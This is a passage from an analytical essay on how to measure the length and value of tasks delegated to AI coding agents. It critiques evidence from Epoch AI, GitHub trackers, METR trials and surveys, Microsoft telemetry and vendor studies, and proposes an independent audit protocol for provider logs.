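Epoch AI's summary compares 2% in spring 2025 with 8% a year later, but the 2% is based on two days. Measured from the summer, the share rose more than elevenfold instead of fourfold. Growth in the 12-hour share also depends on the baseline, at 1.7-fold from the spring and 3.5-fold from the summer. The repository opened in mid-April 2025, and a new project may get unusually large additions at first, so I would trust the summer as a baseline more than the spring.

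The intervals are also too narrow because they treat every contributor-day as independent, but the days come from 41 people, some of whom probably have many heavy days. If the 844 days in the last quarter were spread evenly over all 41 people, and days from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen from 6.8–9.9% to about 6–11%. Its lower end would almost reach the spring 2025 interval but would still be far above the summer one.

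The dates are uncertain too, because Epoch AI assigns work to the day when engineers recorded their changes. An engineer who works eight hours a day for three days and records everything on the third would appear to have done 24 hours of work that day, even without AI. Epoch AI has nothing to check this approximation against.

The result also depends on the scale of the judges' time estimates. If they estimate half the true time, the 25.1% of days they put at 12 hours or more represent 24 or more real hours.

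Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. For example, if an agent writes 800 lines where a person would have written 200, the judges estimate the time to produce all 800 lines.

Still, this is better evidence than a threshold share in one respect: a user can't raise it just by asking for more, because the work has to end up in the product. It also stayed low in late 2025 and rose in early 2026, the period in which OpenAI reported its growth in long requests. But engineers who build Codex are among its least typical users, and a public repository doesn't show their private work.

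### What GitHub trackers can detect

Trackers count agents' work across public GitHub by looking for traces such as an agent's own account, a credit in a commit message or a settings file for a particular agent. Different traces can give very different results. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' commits and compared the results with a separate dataset of pull requests.

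| Agent | Pull requests | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and the commits run a few months later, but that can't explain such a complete reversal. The cloud version of Codex opens pull requests, and projects often combine each one into a single commit when they merge it, which removes the agent's attribution. Claude Code usually commits directly and names itself in the commit. Even for Claude Code, a search for only its official account finds 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the total.

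The mix of work a study finds also depends on whether it counts pull requests or commits. New features made up 45% of pull requests by Devin, another coding agent, but 21% of its commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits.

Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, reports a much higher total for Codex. Its *OpenAI Codex* counted 5.1 million pull requests from the cloud service by 9 June 2026. Amplifying calls this a minimum because developers who run Codex on their own computers submit the work under their own names. In late October, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* showed about 1.6 million marked pull requests a week for Claude Code and 334,000 for Codex, the opposite of the ranking in the older dataset.

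Some of these are rough estimates. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* warns that large counts based on agents' declared credits can swing by 30 to 40% between runs, so a jump of a third in a month could be noise. Amplifying's *Methodology* explains the general approach, but the exact search queries are private, so outsiders can't rerun the counts without asking for access.

LogicStar, which builds agents that repair software, has tracked every public pull request since 15 May 2025 in *Agents in the Wild* and documents its method on GitHub. Its page lists 20.9 million pull requests by humans, with a merge rate of 80.34% that would be 71.6% if requests still open were included. The "human" group must also include pull requests from people whose agents left no trace, which makes it a poor control group.

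Published figures for how much of GitHub involves agents differ mainly because they are shares of different things.

| Share of | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 128,018 projects with traces of an agent | 22.2% to 28.7% | *Agentic Much?* (2026) |
| Commits by Claude Code alone, early 2026 | about 4% | METR |
| Commits in projects with at least one AI-credited commit, March 2026 | 6.7%, up from 1.6% in December | Khosravani and Mockus |
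| Sampled pull requests with an agent's mark, to 27 September 2026 | 32.5% | Amplifying |

These rows do not establish a trend. They probably all miss some agent work. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) concluded this about its own sample, in which agents had built a large proportion of new projects almost entirely. None of the rows measures task length, because a corrected typo and a rewritten payment system each count as one pull request.

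### A merged change may have had no reviewer

On GitHub, people can usually merge their own pull requests unless the project requires someone else's approval. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.51% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that submitted them, compared with 57.63% of human ones. In a sample of 120 Codex pull requests from August, Amplifying found a median time to merge of eight minutes. The median was two and a half hours for those that a person reviewed.

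Estimates of how many agent changes get a review vary widely. According to Amplifying, 3.5% of merged Codex pull requests had any review record, even counting reviews by bots. A smaller sample on the same page gives 19.2% with a human reviewer, or 28.6% in repositories that belong to a company or have at least ten stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). The 3.5% and 19.2% figures can't describe the same set of pull requests, because a human review is also a review record. For all agents together, Amplifying's *Autonomy* reports that 54.5% of 268 merged pull requests in repositories with a company owner or at least ten stars had no human reviewer.

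*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human pull requests.

The disagreement is partly about who counts as a reviewer. In the same data, 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent review. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

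Bot reviews also complicate the count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that, in repositories with both human and agent pull requests, 71.08% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, 57.63% were reviewed only by other agents and 8.08% only by humans.

Even a pull request with a human comment may not have been checked closely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests from popular projects, all with at least one human comment. It found no feedback that led to changes and no corrections by a reviewer in 79.1% of them, including 165 of the 167 from Codex. The code may have been fine as it was, or the reviewer may have only glanced at it.

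Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Among 353 rejected pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were duplicates, were abandoned or were closed for other process reasons, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection. A merge rate therefore doesn't tell us how often agents succeed. A merge among Codex's 41 collaborators probably involves more checking than one in a hobby project, but Epoch AI didn't measure this.

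### Customers' own logs

A customer can link an agent's session to what later happened to the work, even when the code is private. METR, which doesn't sell coding tools, published the prompts it used to analyze its own Claude Code transcripts (METR, 2026), so any company that keeps such transcripts can repeat the analysis.

The transcripts show that agent use varied widely within one small group. In January 2026, the heaviest user averaged 11.3 active hours a day over 26 days, and the lightest averaged 1.3 hours over 11 days. They also had the highest and lowest time savings factors, 11.6 and 2.1. If METR used those active hours to calculate the factors, the heaviest user produced work each active day that would have taken about 130 hours unaided. For the next heaviest user, the figure was about 26 hours.

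Epoch AI estimated that only 5.1% of the Codex engineers' days exceeded 24 hours in the same quarter. METR's method also counts plans, explanations and unmerged code, and its judge tends to overestimate. But even if the 130-hour estimate were three times too high, the true figure would still be more than 40 hours.

In one transcript, a staff member asked the agent, in two messages, to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes without AI, 196 times the roughly four minutes the person spent. But someone working by hand might have looked at three or four tools and picked one.

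METR also compared one person's estimated minutes with the lines of code that person committed per day. Lines of code explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates, so they follow visible output to some extent. The analysis leaves out confidential transcripts, other AI tools and work done without AI.

#### Linking sessions to code

Jellyfish Research links Claude Code logs to its customers' GitHub records. The longest 0.1% of turns in its data produced an average of 0.404 commits and 0.178 merged pull requests each. Since a turn can't produce a fraction of a commit, at least 59% of those turns produced none, and at least 82% led to no merged pull request. Some of the turns were spent answering questions or waiting for tests, and some commits or pull requests may not have been linked to the turns that produced them. Still, the data suggest that an hour-long run doesn't necessarily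 mean an hour of progress.

Jellyfish also reports that long turns with little human involvement added about 11,800 net lines of code, 11 times as many as long turns with close supervision. That could mean unsupervised agents get more done, or that people supervise difficult work more closely and such work takes fewer lines. Jellyfish acknowledges that it can't tell which. Jellyfish sells measurement software, not agents, so it has less reason than Anthropic to make Claude Code look good, but it benefits if managers think agent activity needs measuring.

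*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, summarizes similar data from Faros AI, which also sells engineering analytics. The individual gains among 22,000 developers had persisted as of May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains.

#### Microsoft's engineers

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company offered them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. The researchers had a list of everyone who could have used the tools, which GitHub trackers lack. To estimate what adopters would have done without the agents, they used the output of colleagues who never adopted them, fitted to data from the 461 days before the rollout.

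Adopters merged 24% more pull requests over the next 115 days than the model predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, the estimate was −1.1%, close to the zero expected if the method doesn't produce false gains. The increase was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap, so the effect may or may not have been fading. The 24% is a gain on top of other versions of Copilot, which these engineers already had.

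The study also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the agents on three days, and 50% more when they used them on five or more. The increase may not be entirely due to the agents, because an engineer who spends the week in meetings doesn't use a coding agent or merge much code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore call it an association.

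Under the same design, the gain was 24.9% for Copilot CLI and 11.4% for Claude Code. All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. I would treat the ranking as unproven until someone without a stake replicates the result.

Customer logs can also lack basic information about the agent. At the company He and colleagues studied, the logs didn't record which model a developer was using, so the researchers couldn't tell whether output rose because developers had learned to use the tool or because they had a better model.

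### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can isolate the effect of AI because chance decides which people or tasks use it. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial tested early-2025 tools, so its result is out of date as a measure of today's agents.

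In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. In February 2026, METR reported the raw results and advised against relying on them.

| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
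| Late 2025, from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was selection. Some developers stayed out because they were increasingly reluctant to work without AI, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take them twenty hours if AI could finish them in two.

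In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to four and a half hours each and the other four to one hour each, so the total falls from 50 hours to 31, a 38% reduction. If the developer keeps the four tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, the measured reduction is only 10%.

Developers were also less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the slowest of those tasks, the average time for the rest is too short and AI looks less useful than it is. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made tasks harder to time.

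METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers had become faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but it calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

METR decided to redesign the study. One option is a shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. Another is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back but would no longer test the work they choose themselves. Randomizing people instead of tasks would also stop them from holding tasks back, but even more people might refuse to go without AI, and the results would be less precise. METR's Spanish-language publication list, *Investigación*, includes no newer productivity trial as of 26 August 2026.

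*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) is a reanalysis of METR's published data by someone outside METR. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, with 25% the highest estimate for any one developer. For tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, the estimate was 12%. This suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, but a reanalysis can't include tasks they never submitted.

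Other field experiments also had mixed results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues' review includes some that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a significant increase.

### What workers report

Surveys can cover tasks that don't appear in trials or logs. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mainly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median answer to its one question about speed was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times across three questions. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

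There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and knowing this may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

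METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Two other claims looked doubtful, one person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, and the remaining two hadn't given enough detail to judge.

METR notes that the March 2025 estimate of 1.3 is consistent with what developers in its first trial believed, that AI had made them about 32% more productive. When timed, their tasks took 19% longer with AI, so their productivity was 1 / 1.19, or 0.84 times the level without AI. They had overestimated it by a factor of 1.32 / 0.84, or about 1.6. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same factor, a reported 2 would really be about 1.3. Nobody has measured the 2026 factor, and the survey asked about value rather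 than time, so this calculation only shows how much a known bias could matter.

Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. This is weaker evidence of value than it sounds, because they didn't have to pay and METR had Claude estimate their salaries from their employers and locations.

### What firms report

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a much better sample for measuring adoption, because it regularly asks a large, representative group of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The question originally covered only AI used in producing goods or services, but in late 2025 the Bureau broadened it to any business function.

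The new wording includes a manufacturer that uses AI only to write advertisements or keep its books. Suppose 9 firms in 100 use AI to produce what they sell and another 6 use it only in the office. The reported share would rise from 9% to 15% with no change in what any firm does. A chart that spans the change in wording shows growth that didn't happen, and only figures collected under the same wording are comparable.

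Both versions count firms that use any kind of AI, so a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot for menu ideas counts the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. The survey can help test whether AI has spread to most businesses, but not whether people are delegating longer tasks.

### Which source answers which question

None of these sources measures the length of the tasks that ordinary Codex users request. Epoch AI's repository study and METR's transcripts come closest, but they estimate task length for small and unusual groups.

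| Source | How long are the tasks? | Did anyone accept the work? | Did AI cause a gain? | How many people use agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's repository study | Estimated hours per day of merged work | Merged, but review unknown | No comparison group | No, one project |
| GitHub trackers | No | Merged or not, with disputed review rates | No | A minimum for public code |
| METR's transcripts | Estimated hours per session | Inferred from the user's reactions | No comparison group | No, seven people |
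| Jellyfish's linked logs | No, only how long turns last | Commits and merges | No comparison group | No, only its customers |
| Microsoft's telemetry | No | Merged pull requests | Probably, but not randomized | Yes, inside Microsoft |
| METR's trials | Recorded times for submitted tasks | No | Yes, but only for tasks developers submit | No |
| METR's worker survey | No | No | Only in workers' own opinion | No, unrepresentative sample |
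| Census Bureau survey | No | No | No | Share of firms using any AI |

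## Designing and auditing an independent measurement

Only AI providers see directly what people do with their tools, as Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) pointed out, so measuring the length of ordinary Codex users' tasks requires OpenAI's cooperation. The measurement can still be independent if people outside the company choose the method, run it and publish the results whether or not the company likes them.

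### Who wrote the Codex paper

Four of the paper's six authors work at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues disclose in the acknowledgements that the other two, David Holtz of Columbia Business School and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, contributed as paid contractors for the company. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was one of the paper's reviewers. Johnston and colleagues don't explain in the acknowledgements what reviewers could change. The Next Web noted that OpenAI was considering going public, which gave the company a reason to show growth.

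Selection is a more likely problem than invented data, which nothing suggests. A team has to choose among several defensible thresholds, baseline months and charts, and its choices can all favor the same conclusion without anyone intending it. These concerns don't make the numbers wrong, and the paper includes results that a marketing department would have left out, such as the finding that fewer than 1% of individual users had tried Codex.

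Insiders can also run checks that outsiders can't. An automated classifier sorted Codex users into developers, knowledge workers and personal users. To test it, Johnston and colleagues compared its labels with the job titles in OpenAI's HR records for a small sample of employees. The classifier labelled over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as knowledge workers.

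A vendor's study can establish quantities that its account records count directly, and it can show large changes if the method stays constant. It is much weaker evidence for a level that depends on a model judge, such as the estimate that 25.6% of users had a request above eight hours.

### Claude rates Claude's share of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, and Anthropic had its own models do the rating.

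According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above.

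The line between close direction and supervision is vague, and a model acting as judge may rate AI work too highly. Suppose exactly 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and the judge wrongly rated one in ten AL3 items as AL4. A reported share of 26% would then mean a true share of 19%.

The February figure limits how large this error can be. With the same generous judge, the February share could have stayed below 1% only if less than a tenth of the work was at AL3 then, which would mean AI's role really did grow enormously. If more of the work was at AL3, the judge can't have been that generous. The rise could be an artefact only if the judge or the records changed after February. The records may well have changed, because agents that write their own progress reports leave more traces of AI work, whoever directed it.

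Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It would help a lot to have people from outside the company rate a few hundred of the same work items without seeing the model's ratings.

### State the quantity and list the population

The following protocol is for Codex, but it would suit any agent whose provider keeps logs. It starts with a one-sentence definition of the measure that leaves nothing to the judge's discretion, such as "the share of requests in a calendar month that would take an experienced person who already knows the project more than eight hands-on hours." The auditors would report finished and unfinished requests separately. They would also report the share for a fixed group of accounts, to show the trend without the effect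 of new users.

The sampling frame is the list of accounts from which the auditors draw their sample. OpenAI's frame for measuring task length left out business accounts and people who opted out of having their data used for training. An auditor should start from every account active that month and report how many accounts each exclusion removes.

The auditors then pick users at random and draw a fixed number of requests from each. They have to weight the results by how many requests each user sent, because otherwise someone who sent ten requests counts as much as someone who sent a thousand.

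### How many requests to draw

For a share p and a margin of error d, a 95% interval requires n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² independent requests. If the true share is 2% and the auditors want a margin of half a percentage point, n = 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.000025, or about 3,000.

Requests from the same person are correlated, because someone who hands over one day-long job probably hands over others. With m requests per user and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot would have to measure the actual value.

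| Requests drawn per user | Variance multiplied by | Requests needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5,700 | 570 |
| 21 | 3 | 9,000 | 430 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 33,000 | 330 |

Past a certain point, taking more requests from the same users adds almost no precision. With this correlation between a user's requests, the auditors need at least 300 users, however many requests they take from each.

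Johnston and colleagues handle clustering properly elsewhere in their paper. For their charts of task types, they use a cluster bootstrap, repeatedly resampling whole users and recalculating the result, which gives an interval without guessing ρ. Those charts use 4% of users, while the chart of task length uses 0.1% and its caption doesn't include an interval.

Detecting a change takes more data than measuring a level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% between two months, the auditors need about 3,800 independent requests from each month, or about 11,500 if clustering triples the variance. A model can score that many transcripts cheaply, but a bigger sample doesn't correct the model's scoring errors.

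### Freeze the judge

The auditors should record the judge model's exact version, since one model name can cover several, along with the prompt, the reasoning setting and the rule for which part of a transcript the judge reads. They should also rescore the same 500 old transcripts every month. If the new estimates drift by more than the usual variation between runs, something in the judge has changed.

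Providers eventually retire models, so when a judge is replaced, the auditors score one full month with both the old judge and the new one. Suppose the old judge rates 2.0% of that month's requests above eight hours and the new one rates 3.1% above eight hours. If the new judge's figure is 3.4% a month later, the share has grown by about a tenth. Comparing 3.4% with 2.0% would wrongly show growth of 70%. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids the problem because the auditors can keep their own copy.

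### Time people on matching tasks

To check the judge's estimates of how many hours tasks take, auditors have to time people doing tasks by hand. They can't give a customer's confidential code to a stranger, so they need a matched sample of tasks that are similar in kind and size and whose owners agree to share them. If the protocol specifies a worker who knows the project, the auditors also have to recruit such people, for example the maintainers of the software the task comes from.

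Twenty tasks at each of three lengths is a reasonable start.

- **About half an hour:** 20 tasks, 10 hours
- **About 4 hours:** 20 tasks, 80 hours
- **About 16 hours:** 20 tasks, 320 hours

The total is 410 person-hours, and the longest tasks take 78% of it. At the $50 and $150 an hour that METR paid in its productivity trials, this costs $20,500 to $61,500. Having a second person do every task shows how much people differ, but doubles the cost.

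If the judge's errors have a log standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier invented example, 20 tasks are enough to estimate its average bias at that length to within a factor of about 1.4. That is precise enough to detect a judge that consistently estimates twice the true length. Cutting the longest group to ten tasks would save 160 hours, but the uncertainty would grow to a factor of about 1.6 at the length that matters most for an eight-hour threshold.

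Finding tasks that really take 16 hours is harder than paying for them, because most tasks that the judge estimates at 16 hours would be shorter. In the invented population with a median of 30 minutes, tasks with that estimate would really take a median of about 4 hours, and only about 15% would take more than eight. An experienced person should therefore read each candidate and estimate its length before it enters the longest group.

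METR's test suite contains at least one task near the threshold. Understanding AI describes it as speeding up a Python tool for testing trades by writing custom code for graphics processors, which took programmers about eight hours. Unlike a customer's request for "a better dashboard," such a task has a clear goal. Sixty tasks also can't cover every kind of work. Divided among the ten broad categories into which Johnston and colleagues sort requests, they come to six per category and only two at each length.

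If someone gives up on a task after 12 hours, the auditors should keep the attempt in the data and record its time as "at least 12 hours."

### Ask the people who received the work

Researchers already have ways of rating work without asking another model. For the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, people compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The index measures the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, *Our latest work* reported in November.

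For requests from real customers, the best rater is usually the customer who asked for the work, because only they know what they wanted. Auditors should ask about events rather than impressions: whether the customer used the result, how long they spent repairing it, and whether they would have done the job at all without the agent. Auditors should ask again a month later, since some errors, such as a misapplied exchange-rate rule, surface only after everyone has approved the work.

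Surveys can mislead even when respondents are willing to answer. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of a model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people rarely give calibrated answers to such questions.

Missing replies can add more uncertainty than a small sample. If 300 of 1,000 customers reply and 240 of them used the result, the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on the 700 who didn't reply. If the auditors instead pay 200 customers to reply, and 180 do, of whom 144 used the result, the range narrows to 72% to 82%. The smaller survey is better even after allowing for its larger sampling error.

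### Register the analysis, then publish it

Before seeing any results, the auditors should deposit a dated plan in a public registry. The plan has to set the baseline month, the thresholds, the exclusions and how to treat incomplete months. These choices can change the result. OpenAI's growth figure, for example, is tenfold in one version and twelvefold in another.

The auditors also need a contract that lets them publish even if the share has fallen. A fixed schedule, such as publishing every quarter, also helps because the company can't delay publication until the results look good. Anthropic plans to publish its research metrics regularly, according to Mint.

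### Run the code where the logs are

The logs can stay with the provider. The auditors write the code that samples transcripts, judges them and totals the results, and they test it on made-up transcripts in the provider's format. The provider's security staff inspect the code for anything that could leak customers' text. The code then runs on the provider's machines, and only the totals leave those machines.

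This leaves the provider two ways to influence the result. It could tamper with the list of accounts or with the draw. To prevent tampering with the draw, the provider first freezes the list and publishes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditors wait until the hash is published to pick the random number that determines which accounts the code draws.

To test the list, the auditors can open 50 ordinary accounts without telling the provider which ones they are, and later check that all 50 appear. If the provider had left out a random 10% of accounts, the chance of all 50 appearing would be only 0.5%. If it had left out 1%, the chance would be about 61%, so this test catches large omissions but not small ones. It also can't reveal activity that the provider never logged. The auditors have to remove their own requests before calculating anything.

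### What outsiders have seen so far

METR has obtained steadily more access, mostly from Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it again read the unredacted version and published an appendix on how the review worked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists further unpublished material that Anthropic shared, including an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for research acceleration, and the staff survey's questions.

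In February 2026, METR also began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR published the result in May and describes it as an assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

The closest precedent for an audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

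METR reached its own conclusions, but its independence has limits. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. An evaluator that will need these companies' cooperation again has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

Anthropic has also promised to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics like the automation index. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR's November work was separate from this plan.

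As METR and Anthropic describe them, all these arrangements concern the companies' own models, staff and internal agents, not the tasks that customers hand over. But they show that a developer will let outsiders examine material far more sensitive than a monthly figure for the share of requests that are long.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

An independent measurement doesn't require anyone to read customers' requests, which contain private code, contracts and medical questions that a provider can reasonably refuse to show to strangers. OpenAI's researchers used automated classifiers and did not read the underlying messages, and Anthropic (2026) measured task length and success by asking Claude about anonymized transcripts. Outsiders could send the same kind of question through the same pipeline.

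Totals can also reveal private information if a group is so small that a reader can guess who is in it. Johnston and colleagues already guard against this by blacking out job titles that appear in fewer than two outside organizations, unless OpenAI's own staff hold them. Consent is a harder problem, because if the auditors may use only accounts that allow training, their figure will leave out the same accounts as OpenAI's. They could ask a random sample of business customers for permission to run the judge on their requests, and report how many refused.

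The objection about secrecy is stronger. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi particularly regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for judging how far the acceleration could go.

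That argument is reasonable for training methods, but it hardly applies to usage. Knowing that 2% of requests take more than eight hours doesn't help a competitor build a better model. Requests per user might reveal something about costs or capacity, but the provider can publish them as an index, with the first month set to 1, as Johnston and colleagues do for user growth. If the provider wants to withhold anything else, a good minimum is METR's terms, under which the auditors disclose every redaction and whether the result depends on it.

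For a company with millions of users, 410 hours of timing is a small expense. A frozen judge can produce the monthly figure while people repeat the timing once a year, or sooner if the mix of users changes a lot. Staff time probably costs more than the timing, given that METR's assessment covered 11 weeks of data. Recruitment could be the hardest part, as METR's second trial showed.

A provider that refuses access altogether can still publish more data. Anthropic openly publishes the data behind its Economic Index, which lets outsiders build on its analysis. But they would need the transcripts to rate the requests again with a different judge.

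### What a published figure must disclose

The left column of this table gives the list, and the right column applies the list to OpenAI's figure that 25.6% of individual Codex users sent a request above eight hours in May 2026.

| The publisher should disclose | The Codex figure |
|---|---|
| The exact quantity, and whether it counts users, requests or hours | Yes |
| Who was eligible, and how many people each exclusion removed | Eligibility only |
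| The number of users and requests in the sample | No |
| Which days of data are missing | Only that February and March are partial |
| Requests per user in each month | No |
| The judge's exact version, settings and prompt | Model name and prompt |
| What the judge read | Unclear |
| The kind of worker the judge imagined | "An experienced human" |
| How failed and repeated requests count | No, though the prompt implies that they count in full |
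| A comparison with measured human times near the threshold | No, only contest problems |
| An interval that allows for clustering by user | No |
| Whether the judge or prompt changed between months | No, though the paper describes only one of each |
| The share of requests above the threshold | No |
| The same share for a fixed group of users | No |
| When the authors chose the threshold and baseline | No |
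| Who wrote, paid for and reviewed the study | Yes |
| Who could block or redact results, and whether they did | No |
| What outsiders can rerun, and how | The prompt, but not the sample |
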